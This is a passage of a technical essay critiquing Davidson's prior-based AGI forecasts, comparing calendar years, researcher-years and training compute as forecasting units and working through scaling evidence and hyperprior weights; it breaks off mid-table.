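The same stretch of AI history can be described as 64 years of work by a serious field, 159 ordinary years of research, or about 4,100 increases in the compute record. All three descriptions are true, but they place AI in different reference classes, and only the count in years comes with a list of other ambitious projects for comparison.

More data can help with part of this. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once can use statistical tools to minimise the reference class problem, although they can't solve it for a single case. The arrival of AGI is a single case, so a forecaster could only benefit from scale by applying one method to many technologies, which requires a unit that makes sense for all of them.

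Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a further difficulty about which descriptions one may extend from past cases to future ones. He defined "grue" as applying to things that people examine before some future date and find to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue, even though the past evidence fits both descriptions. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in successful predictions.

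It is easy to build a grue-like unit for AGI. Let a trial be a calendar year until the end of 2020 and a single day from then on. At the end of 2020 this unit agrees with calendar years on everything that has happened, namely 64 trials and 64 failures. But the sixteen years to the end of 2036 contain 5,844 days, so with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the forecast is

5844/(299 + 64 + 5844) = 94%.

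No sensible person would accept this unit, because nothing supports its assumption that a day of research from 2021 onwards is worth a whole year of research before then. Every unit makes an assumption, so that alone is not a reason to reject it. A defender of compute who has shown that calendar years are not neutral therefore still has to show that compute's assumption is reasonable.

### Comparing the assumptions

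Three considerations help separate good units from bad ones: how specific the unit's assumption is, whether someone could have made it without knowing how AI would turn out, and whether it applies to technologies other than AI. The table covers the units behind Davidson's headline figures.

| | Calendar years | Running total of researcher-years | Record compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one has to assume | AI's inputs grow about as fast as those of other ambitious fields | Progress depends on total research effort, with diminishing returns | Progress depends on the computation behind the largest single system, at a fixed exchange rate with research effort |
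| Open to a forecaster in 1956? | Yes | Yes, though the data on typical growth came later | As one candidate among several, with little reason to favour it |
| Usable for other technologies? | Yes | Yes, where someone can count the researchers | Hardly at all |

Calendar years carry the least specific assumption of these units. But a vague assumption can still be false, and this one is false on Davidson's preferred estimate of how fast AI research had been growing. His other sources differ widely enough that the question is still open. Even so, a vague assumption that conflicts with the best available data is not obviously better than a more specific one that may be true.

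The compute assumption is by far the most specific. It includes claims about which input matters (computation), which part of that input matters (the largest run) and how much it is worth compared with people. Any of these could be wrong while the others were right.

As discussed earlier under hindsight, compute was a possible unit in 1956 but not the obvious choice. Researcher-years have a better claim, since Turing had already estimated the work of programming a machine in those terms. The logarithmic scale was also available, because in 1939 the statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended giving equal ratios equal probability for unknown positive quantities. The growth equation dates only from 1995, and Davidson's figure for typical growth uses data up to 2014, so a strict cut-off at 1956 would exclude both. That seems too strict, because Davidson wanted to keep out what people had learned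 from the methods and achievements of AI, and neither the equation nor the figure was learned from AI.

The most useful thing to consider about a unit is whether it works for other technologies, because forecasters can then check it against them. Davidson proposed a test on what people in 1920 expected to matter. One could run it in calendar years with a history book, and in researcher-years with much more work. Researcher-years might even do better. Davidson discusses applying his framework to the alchemists' goal of turning lead into gold, and notes that very few researchers now work on it. A forecaster who counts calendar years would still add a full trial every year, while one who counts researcher-years would add almost nothing.

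Nobody could run the test with compute as the unit, because the aeroplane and penicillin arrived before electronic computers, and the amount of calculation behind most later inventions is a poor measure of how hard people were trying. Counting the money spent on a field's largest project would be more general, since it would also cover telescopes and particle accelerators. But spending accounts for only 6.7 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude by which record compute rose between 1956 and 2020. The other 11 come from the falling price of computation, and they count as progress towards AGI only for someone who already believes that computation is what AGI needs.

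A unit that applies to only one field can be reasonable. Particle physicists measure their prospects of finding a heavy new particle by the energy of their accelerators, because making a heavier particle takes more energy. They have a theory of how the discovery would come about, and it has a long record of success. A forecaster who counts compute needs a theory of how AGI would come about with a similar record.

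The reply therefore refutes the claim that 4% is the theory-free answer. Taken seriously, it leads to using researcher-years as the unit, which gives a forecast of about 8% and relies on assumptions about research in general. Using compute requires an additional claim about AI. Other technologies cannot be used to test that claim, so the evidence for it has to come from the history of AI itself.

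## The reply that compute has predicted progress

A defender of the compute unit can point out that, over several decades, systems that used more computation generally did better. If compute has tracked progress that closely, a forecaster who uses it is learning from experience, as Kahneman's team could have done by asking about earlier curriculum projects.

This reply works only if compute has predicted progress better than the passage of time or the number of researchers would have. Compute's success in predicting chess ratings and benchmark scores must also be evidence about the chance of AGI, which is a very different thing to predict.

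### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and computing power from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power. (Elo, in the table, is a scale of playing strength on which 242 points is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster.)

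| Field | Measure of performance | Effect of ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 31 | 88% |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 104 | 49% |
| US weather forecasts | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36 °F lower | 18 to 22 | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 5 | 87% |
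| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 33 | 85% |

On these lines, each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement. This supports the logarithmic scale behind Davidson's percentages, and some of the data come from outside AI.

Some of the samples are small. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five contained enough information to estimate the computation used. The oil result covers only BP, because two other companies had too few data points and Chevron's figures looked unreliable. In all five fields, people also kept buying more powerful computers, presumably because it was worthwhile. Fields where it wasn't would be less likely to be included in such a list.

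A bigger difficulty is that computing power grew steadily over time. Chess programs used about 0.14 orders of magnitude more computing power each year, which corresponds to 34 Elo points on the fitted line. They gained 37.6 points a year. Extrapolating from dates alone would therefore have given much the same forecast as extrapolating from computing power.

Thompson and colleagues cite engineering experiments to defend a causal reading. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a calculation for twice as long as usual to find out whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. Such experiments are good evidence that extra computation helps a given program, but they don't establish how much of the historical improvement came from computation, because the programs were getting better too. The chess analysis attributes 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and leaves 12% for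 everything else, such as better algorithms. Yet Thompson and colleagues also mention a study of a modern chess program running on an ordinary computer from 1994. The program would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. A regression on computing power alone attributes to it any other improvement that came at the same time.

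Oil exploration is the exception, because the task gets harder over time. Companies drill the easy wells first, and with fixed computing power BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. Thompson and colleagues removed that trend before measuring the effect of computing power, but they had only 33 data points, all from BP.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared hardware and algorithms more directly, in areas including chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers and some kinds of machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, though the data were often noisy. On those figures, hardware accounted for half to two-thirds of the progress.

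The data for chess, Go, weather and oil also use a different unit from Davidson's. They describe the power of the computer that runs the program, whereas Davidson counts the computation used beforehand to develop a system.

### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

Research on language models comes closer to his unit because it measures compute during training. Davidson cited an early example, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues revised in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, recount that Kaplan's team recommended putting less of any extra compute into data, while Hoffmann's found that the model and its data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the difference partly to the small size of the earlier models. Errors fell smoothly with compute either way, but the rate depended on how developers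 divided the compute between model size and data.

These laws predict errors on text, and a forecaster cares about what systems can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to bridge that gap by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

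score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α is a constant for each benchmark that reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't build in any link between compute and capability. Capability nevertheless rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is probably the best evidence for the reply.

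The reply still leaves open how much of the rise in capability compute caused. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training method but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On average, multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 units of capability. The best models overall had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods. Results vary enough between families that the contribution from better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. On the central estimate, growth in training compute accounts for a little under half of recent progress.

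*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post on tmychow's personal blog, makes a similar comparison. It estimates how benchmark performance rises with compute from eight Llama 3 models released within eight months of one another. It then uses that estimate to predict the performance of GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. The result is less favorable on the scale from Ho and colleagues. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 units above GPT-4, and the extra compute alone would predict 0.39. But nearly two years separated the two models, and at 0.3 units a year, better methods should have added more than half a unit to the gain from compute.

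### Splitting the credit between compute and algorithms

All such estimates depend on separating compute from algorithms, which is difficult. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the same performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The study couldn't distinguish better methods from better training data. It also compared models whose developers had chosen how much compute to use.

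Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this choice creates a bias. Developers usually test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding on the size of the full run. A company with unusually good algorithms might spend more because the run looks promising, or less because it is already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, true algorithmic progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on which tendency prevailed. His rough first estimate is that the 2024 study overstated progress about ninefold, though he lists other possible reasons for the discrepancy on which he bases that figure. He recommends experiments that vary compute or algorithms at random.

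Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues favour compute. They trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Together these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at an easy level of performance and 29 times less at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The advantage reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute developers were using in 2023. With the revised scaling recipe and the smaller improvements included, they could account for a 3,360-fold reduction in compute, and 88% of that, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help mainly at large scale.

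They conclude that compute may explain most of what others had attributed to the passage of time. The conclusion depends on a long extrapolation from models a single researcher could train to runs of more than 10^22 FLOP. They also concede that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as Transformers, and that their analysis stops in 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had grown slowly, they might have looked for different algorithms and found them. In that case, compute growth would have affected the direction of research more than its pace.

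In either case, Davidson's exchange rate X is a problem, because it has to stay fixed as both inputs grow. If the benefit of an algorithm depends on how much compute is available, no fixed rate exists. The Transformer became worth 352 times as much as an LSTM only with enough computation, so there is no clear way to divide the credit between the algorithm and the compute.

Davidson's estimate of X, which he based on image recognition, depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen anyway. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and about every three weeks at 88%. Davidson took one doubling of researcher-years to last about seven years, a period that contains 11 halvings at the lower accuracy and 125 at the higher. Setting X to 125 in his formula lowers the conservative compute forecast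 from 6.9% to about 0.5%, though that rate of progress is hardly credible as a lasting one. Setting X to 11 still lowers the forecast to 4.1%, just below the result from counting years.

### When capability rose without a record

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. They score 2.09 and 2.65 on the scale from Ho and colleagues, a gap of about a year's normal progress at the frontier. With unchanged methods, closing that gap would have taken about 28 times as much training compute. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 can't have set a record for training compute, and someone counting trials Davidson's way would have counted none for it.

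Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the very largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform their rivals. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4, and tripling compute corresponds to only about 0.18 units.

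Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques based on reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

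This is awkward for a unit that counts each 1% increase in total compute as a trial. Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training. Tripling the pre-training raises total compute from 101 to 301, which adds about 110 trials. Tripling the post-training raises it from 101 to 103, which adds only 2. Epoch AI estimates that the two changes are about equally useful, yet the first counts for about 55 times as many trials. The disparity fades as post-training takes up more of the budget, which is why Epoch AI thought the slowdown in training compute would be temporary. But in the meantime, the value of a 1% increase in total compute was far from constant.

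A defender can reply that the problem is the proxy. Davidson said that he would ideally have counted all the compute used in AI research, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Measuring trials by total compute would therefore have given plenty of them between the two models.

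That is a fair defence of compute in general, but the forecaster has now changed the unit after seeing which version fits, and a forecast is difficult to refute if forecasters can redefine its unit after each surprise. There are other choices of the same kind. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, forecasters could count the large model's compute towards the smaller model or leave it out, and Epoch AI regards this as an open question.

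A further complication is that Davidson's unit counts only the compute used in development and leaves out compute at run time. Models that reason at length before answering use much more compute for each answer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Davidson's definition of AGI does include running costs, since the software must cost no more than a human. Suppose a system could do every cognitive task in 2030, but at fifty times the cost of a human worker. If computation then became fifty times cheaper, the system would meet the definition without any new training, and Davidson's count would include no trial at the time AGI arrived.

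### Years, researchers and compute rose together

The difficulty with the chess ratings affects the whole history of AI. Suppose that capability S depends on both the logarithm of compute and the passage of time, which stands in for everything else that improves:

S = β log C + γt.

If compute grows at a steady rate, so that log C = gt, then

S = (βg + γ)t.

The historical record shows only the sum βg + γ, not how much came from compute (βg) and how much from other improvements (γ). In chess, compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. These figures are equally consistent with compute producing all the gains, at 269 points per order of magnitude, with compute adding 134 points per order of magnitude and other improvements adding 19 points a year, or with compute contributing nothing. Departures from steady growth and experiments that hold the program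 fixed help a little to separate the two, but the long smooth trend that makes the case for compute look persuasive contains almost no information about compute's share.

Counting researchers leads to the same problem, because AI research also grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, illustrate this with data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's total research compute also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate.

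Whitfill and colleagues derive from these facts a strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in the time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's growth model, with compute for experiments taking the place of researchers. In the long run, algorithmic quality and the time horizon then each grow at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

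They checked one consequence by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. When they fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, training compute explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The relationship spans about four orders of magnitude of compute and levels off somewhat at the top. They don't regard this result as decisive, and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, not measured directly. The horizons are also open to challenge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and assesses how useful the horizons are as a measure of capability.

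The comparison within families shows that compute matters when the algorithms are fixed. The claim that compute also drives algorithmic progress comes from the assumption that compute is its only input. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and get the same equation if researchers and compute grow at similar rates. So the history they use fits equally well whether algorithmic progress comes from compute alone or from compute and researchers together.

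Compute and calendar years give different measures of progress only when compute growth changes pace, and it has sped up. The compute record rose by about 0.28 orders of magnitude a year on average between 1956 and 2020, and by about 0.64 a year from 2020 to 2025. If compute is the right unit, those five years contained as much progress as eleven or twelve years at the earlier pace. Few benchmarks last long enough to test this. The acceleration also began around 2012, when developers started spending heavily on deep learning, so compute, methods and the number of people in the field changed together and their effects are hard to separate.

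A second change of pace is more informative. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The growth of the largest training runs shows no matching acceleration, and Epoch AI notes that the most capable models were using less compute than that trend would suggest. A forecaster tracking the largest runs would not have predicted the change. This evidence is weak, however, because the method Ho and colleagues used also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

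A slowdown in compute growth would test the units better. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues. If compute growth slows but capability keeps improving at the same pace, it will be hard to defend compute as the unit for predicting progress.

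### Tests on other technologies

Outside AI, forecasters have compared time and effort as predictors of technology costs. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall at a steady rate each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The choice between these laws closely resembles the choice between calendar years and researcher-years.

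In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date. They derived a formula for the expected size of the errors, and it described many different technologies well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law with Wright's law and shows why it is difficult to tell which forecasts better. Cumulative production usually grows along a smooth exponential, and then the two laws give similar forecasts. Wright's law can show an advantage only if production grows unevenly. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was "not far behind".

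These tests give some support to forecasting technology from trends, and they slightly favour effort over calendar time as a predictor. But they concern costs, which forecasters can observe every year, while AGI is a one-time milestone. Testing Davidson's units would require choosing a set of past goals without knowing which succeeded, applying each unit to all of them, and scoring the resulting probabilities. His proposed test on the ambitions of 1920 would do something similar, though without compute.

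### Forecasts from Moravec to Cotra

Moravec made an early compute-based forecast of AI in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10^13 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. His hardware forecast was very good, since supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but that was not enough to produce anything close to human-level AI.

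In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029. The prediction looked eccentric for most of the following two decades and looks much less so now. Besides the hardware trend, it relied on the assumption that researchers would have worked out the software by then.

Cotra's 2020 draft gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. She revised her forecast partly because she had adopted a lower bar for what would count as transformative, and partly because deep learning had kept improving with scale. Both reasons concern the abilities of AI systems, and compute had not grown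 much faster than she expected.

This record is weak evidence either way, because it contains only a few forecasts by people who read one another, and most of the predicted dates have not arrived yet. Unlike Davidson, who spread the requirement over dozens of orders of magnitude, the forecasters estimated how much compute would be enough and asked when it would be affordable. The absence of the AI that Moravec predicted counts against an estimate of 10^13 operations per second, but hardly at all against Davidson's range, which allows for 10^40 FLOP or more.

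### From a benchmark score to a chance of AGI

Davidson's prior assumes that every 1% increase in the record amount of compute used to develop an AI system has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A smooth curve of benchmark scores would not imply this, even if compute predicted capability perfectly.

The Deep Blue team faced an easier version of the problem, because Kasparov's strength was a known number on the same scale as their machine's. They estimated that each tenfold increase in the machine's speed was worth about 200 Elo points, and used this to calculate the hardware they would need to beat him. Their chance of success was close to zero while the machine was far below his level and rose steeply as it approached, so it would have been a mistake to plan as if each 1% increase in speed added equally to that chance.

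There is no such number for AGI. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their scale to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but admit it is unclear what such scores mean in terms of tasks. A forecaster who knew that AGI required 5 units could use compute to estimate the date and would not need Davidson's method. A forecaster who has no idea where AGI lies on the scale might reasonably spread the probability evenly over it, but the evenness then comes from ignorance of the target, not from how accurately compute predicts the score.

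The better compute predicts capability, the less a forecaster needs a prior that treats research as a series of blind attempts. Compute's success in predicting capability tells us much about AGI only if the scale used to measure capability is informative about AGI. If it is, we should ask how far current systems are from AGI, which is the evidence Davidson set aside.

The evidence supports parts of the method. In both the five fields and the language models, progress has followed the logarithm of compute, so if compute is the unit, it should be counted in percentage increases. Compute also deserves some weight, since capability rises with it even when algorithms stay the same. But the evidence doesn't help set the first-trial probability, and it undermines the exchange rate used to set that probability.

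Davidson anticipated one objection to that rate. Someone who has heard that compute drives AI progress may be surprised that he set X as high as 5, which means a doubling of compute counts for only a fifth as much as a doubling of researcher-years. He answered that compute could have been driving recent progress even if X isn't low, and the arithmetic supports this. At 11% annual growth, researcher-years doubled about 0.15 times a year. From 2020 to 2025, record compute doubled about 2.1 times a year, which at X = 5 equals 0.43 doublings of researcher-years, nearly three times as much. Between 1956 and 2020, the two contributed almost equally. So a forecaster can believe that compute has dominated recent progress and still accept the value of X that gives 7%.

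### Evidence that comes from inside AI

Suppose the evidence for compute were much better than it is. There would still be two ways to read it.

On one reading, this record justifies using compute as the unit for forecasts. An insurer who learns from experience that mileage predicts car accidents better than the age of the car can count miles without adopting a theory of collisions. Likewise, a forecaster who finds that capability has followed compute can count compute without knowing why the two are related. The results from weather forecasting and oil exploration support this reading, because they suggest that more computation tends to help with the problems people use computers to solve. Comparing AI with similar cases in this way is what an outside view requires.

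The other reading is that this evidence confirms the objection. The insurer can learn from thousands of past accidents of the kind it wants to predict, but there are no past cases of AGI to count. Predicting AGI from benchmark scores requires assuming that AGI lies further along the same path, which is a theory of how it will come about. Oil wells and weather forecasts are relevant only if building AGI is the sort of problem that more computation helps solve, which is the point in dispute. The most relevant evidence, from chess programs to GPT-5, consists of achievements of AI research that Davidson's isolated forecaster never hears about.

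These readings are compatible. The evidence can justify counting compute and also make the resulting forecast an inside view, since an inside view may well be correct. But a forecaster can't use the achievements of AI to choose compute as the unit and then exclude them everywhere else because the forecast is supposed to be an outside view. Anyone who accepts the smooth rise of capability with compute as evidence must also accept the rise in capability from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 without a larger training run, the role of better algorithms in perhaps half of the progress, and whatever we can learn from current systems about the distance still to go.

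## Spreading belief across rival units

A forecaster who finds no unit fully convincing can use several, weight each by how much they believe it, and average the forecasts. A compute-based forecast made this way still contains a theory of AI, but other people can see and dispute the weight given to that theory.

Davidson reached his overall estimate this way. He calls the spread of belief a hyperprior, meaning a prior over rival priors, and the procedure has four steps:

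1. Give each rule a starting weight that reflects how plausible it was before anyone tried to build AGI.
2. Multiply each weight by the chance of no AGI so far, according to that rule.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.
4. Average the rules' forecasts using the new weights.

A forecaster has to set the starting weights without considering that AGI hasn't arrived. If they give a rule less weight at the outset because it implied AGI by 1980, the second step will penalise it again for the same failure.

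### Why the weights have to move

Davidson explains the second step with a red button. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average of the two, 40.5%.

Now someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails, so the weights become 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. After rescaling, heads has a weight of 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. A person who kept both weights at one half would still say 40.5%, because they would be ignoring what the silence shows about the coin.

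Davidson admits he once thought updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through a case in which Alex gives equal weight to two views of a button. On one view, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other, the button can't make one. Alex should put the chance of ever hearing a sound at no more than 50%, because half his belief is in a silent button. But because he never changes the weights, he gives every press a 25% chance, which over three presses makes the chance of a sound 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Someone could use these inconsistent answers to sell him a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

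Updating removes the contradiction. Alex's weight on the working button falls to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. His chances for the three presses are then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, which combine to a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. Taking half of 1 − 0.5³ gives the same result.

A forecaster who puts fixed weights on rival units has the same problem as Alex. Averaging the rules' forecasts for the whole period to 2036 gives a different answer from averaging them year by year.

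### Equal thirds, worked through

Suppose a forecaster assigns a weight of one third each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, with 1/300 as the yearly first-trial probability, X = 5 and the conservative spending forecast. Calculated from the same quantities as the forecasts, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 is 299/(299 + 64) for calendar years, 299/(299 + 159) for researcher-years and 27.3/(27.3 + 17.7) for compute.

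| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 33% | 82% | 40% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 33% | 65% | 31% | 8.0% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 33% | 61% | 29% | 6.9% |
| Average, with the updated weights | | | | 6.2% |

Updating the weights doesn't count the failures twice, even though each rule's forecast already allows for them. Starting from 1956, the three rules gave a 3.5%, 5.2% and 4.2% chance that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2036, or 4.3% on average. Their average chance that it wouldn't arrive before 2021 was 69.5%. Dividing 4.3% by 69.5% gives the same 6.2% without updating any weights.

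Updating the weights makes little difference, because keeping them at one third each would have given 6.4%. If the largest system of 2036 costs $100 billion instead of $100 million, the average with updated weights is 7.8%. Epoch AI likewise notes that the hyperprior had no large effect on Davidson's conclusions.

More recent failures to produce AGI barely change the weights on the units. The chance of seeing no AGI by the end of 2025 was 81% for calendar years, 64% for researcher-years and 57% for compute, assuming that the number of researchers kept growing at 11%. The weight on compute therefore falls only from 29% to 28%. Even if record compute rose another millionfold by 2036 without producing AGI, the weight on compute would still be about 27%, so it would probably take a very long time for waiting to settle which unit is right.

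### What failure can tell apart

Davidson ran a similar test on pairs of rules. He gave half the weight to calendar years and half to a second rule, assuming $100 billion of spending where spending mattered, and recorded how the failure to build AGI by 2020 changed the weights.

| Second rule | Its weight in 2020 | Forecast with fixed weights | Forecast with updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
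| Researcher-years, 21% growth | 38% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Compute, lifetime rule | 38% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Compute, evolution rule | 55% | 13% | 14% |

Compute with X = 1 loses more than half of its weight, because it implied a 76% chance of AGI before 2021 and AGI did not arrive. With X = 5, the evidence favours calendar years over compute by a factor of only about 1.4, and with X at about 15 it favours neither. Since all of these rules count compute, their failures test how optimistic each rule was in 1956, not whether compute is the right thing to count.

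The same test separates optimists from pessimists much better when they share a unit. Davidson gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, all in calendar years. By 2020 the weights had shifted to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the forecast for 2036 had fallen from 9.5% to 5.4%.

The evolution rule is the only one in the table that gains weight, because it starts late. This is a loophole, since a forecaster can protect any rule from the update by giving it a late enough start. A forecaster who picks a threshold of 10^21 FLOP in 2021 already knows that no smaller system was AGI. The starting weight on such a rule should therefore be what someone would have given it before seeing those failures, which is hard to judge honestly.

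A forecaster can also give some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, the only hypothesis that failure to build AGI never counts against. When Davidson set this weight at 20% and gave the rest to calendar years, it rose to 23% by 2020. When he gave the rest to compute with X = 1, it rose to 50%, which cut the forecast from 22% to 11%. With some weight on impossibility, a very high first-trial probability can lower the forecast. At a yearly chance of 1/10, the weight on impossibility reaches 67% and the forecast for 2036 is 5.9%, compared with 6.3% at 1/100. Davidson regarded such a large shift towards impossibility as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

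### Davidson's own weights

Davidson used different starting weights for his low, central and high estimates.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

He used equal weights in the central case because his reasons for and against favouring compute roughly cancelled out. The weight on impossibility also covers a view he thought deserved some credence, that AGI requires so many separate achievements that a century of work would almost certainly fail.

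Besides the weights, the low and high cases change the first-trial probability, the start dates and the growth forecasts, so the gap between 1% and 18% is a poor measure of how much the weight on compute matters. Holding everything else at its central value isolates the effect of that weight. With no weight on compute, the one-line formula gives 4.8%. With 30% it gives 7.4%, close to the 7.3% and 7.5% that appear in different parts of his report, and with 40% it gives 8.2%.

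According to an appendix, only 5 points of the 30% weight on compute go to the rule based on the exchange rate between researchers and compute, while the lifetime rule gets 10 and the evolution rule 15. After the update, the evolution rule has about 18% of the total weight and supplies nearly two fifths of the probability of AGI by 2036. If all 30 points went to the exchange-rate rule instead, the forecast would fall to 5.8%. A reader who agrees that compute deserves 30%, but doubts that evolution has much to do with how engineers will build AGI, should therefore have a noticeably lower forecast than Davidson's.

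### Stating how much the success of scaling counts

The failures barely change the weights, so the answer depends largely on the starting weights. Part of compute's third comes from the hindsight discussed earlier, so equal thirds are less neutral than they look.

Splitting the judgment into two steps shows this. The first step sets the weights as a sensible person might have set them in 1956. The second multiplies the odds on compute by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the later evidence is if compute is the right unit than if one of the others is. If someone gave compute 10% in 1956, the odds on it were 1 to 9. A factor of 4.5 raises them to 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. So a forecaster who started at 10% and now gives each unit a third is treating the success of larger systems as 4.5 times more probable if compute is the right unit. Someone who started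 at 5% would need a factor of 9.5.

The next table starts with a 10% weight on compute and 45% on each of the other two units, and weights the two spending forecasts equally. The weights shown also reflect the failures up to 2020.

| Bayes factor for compute | Weight on compute, X = 5 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight on compute, X = 1 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 8% | 6.2% | 3% | 6.3% |
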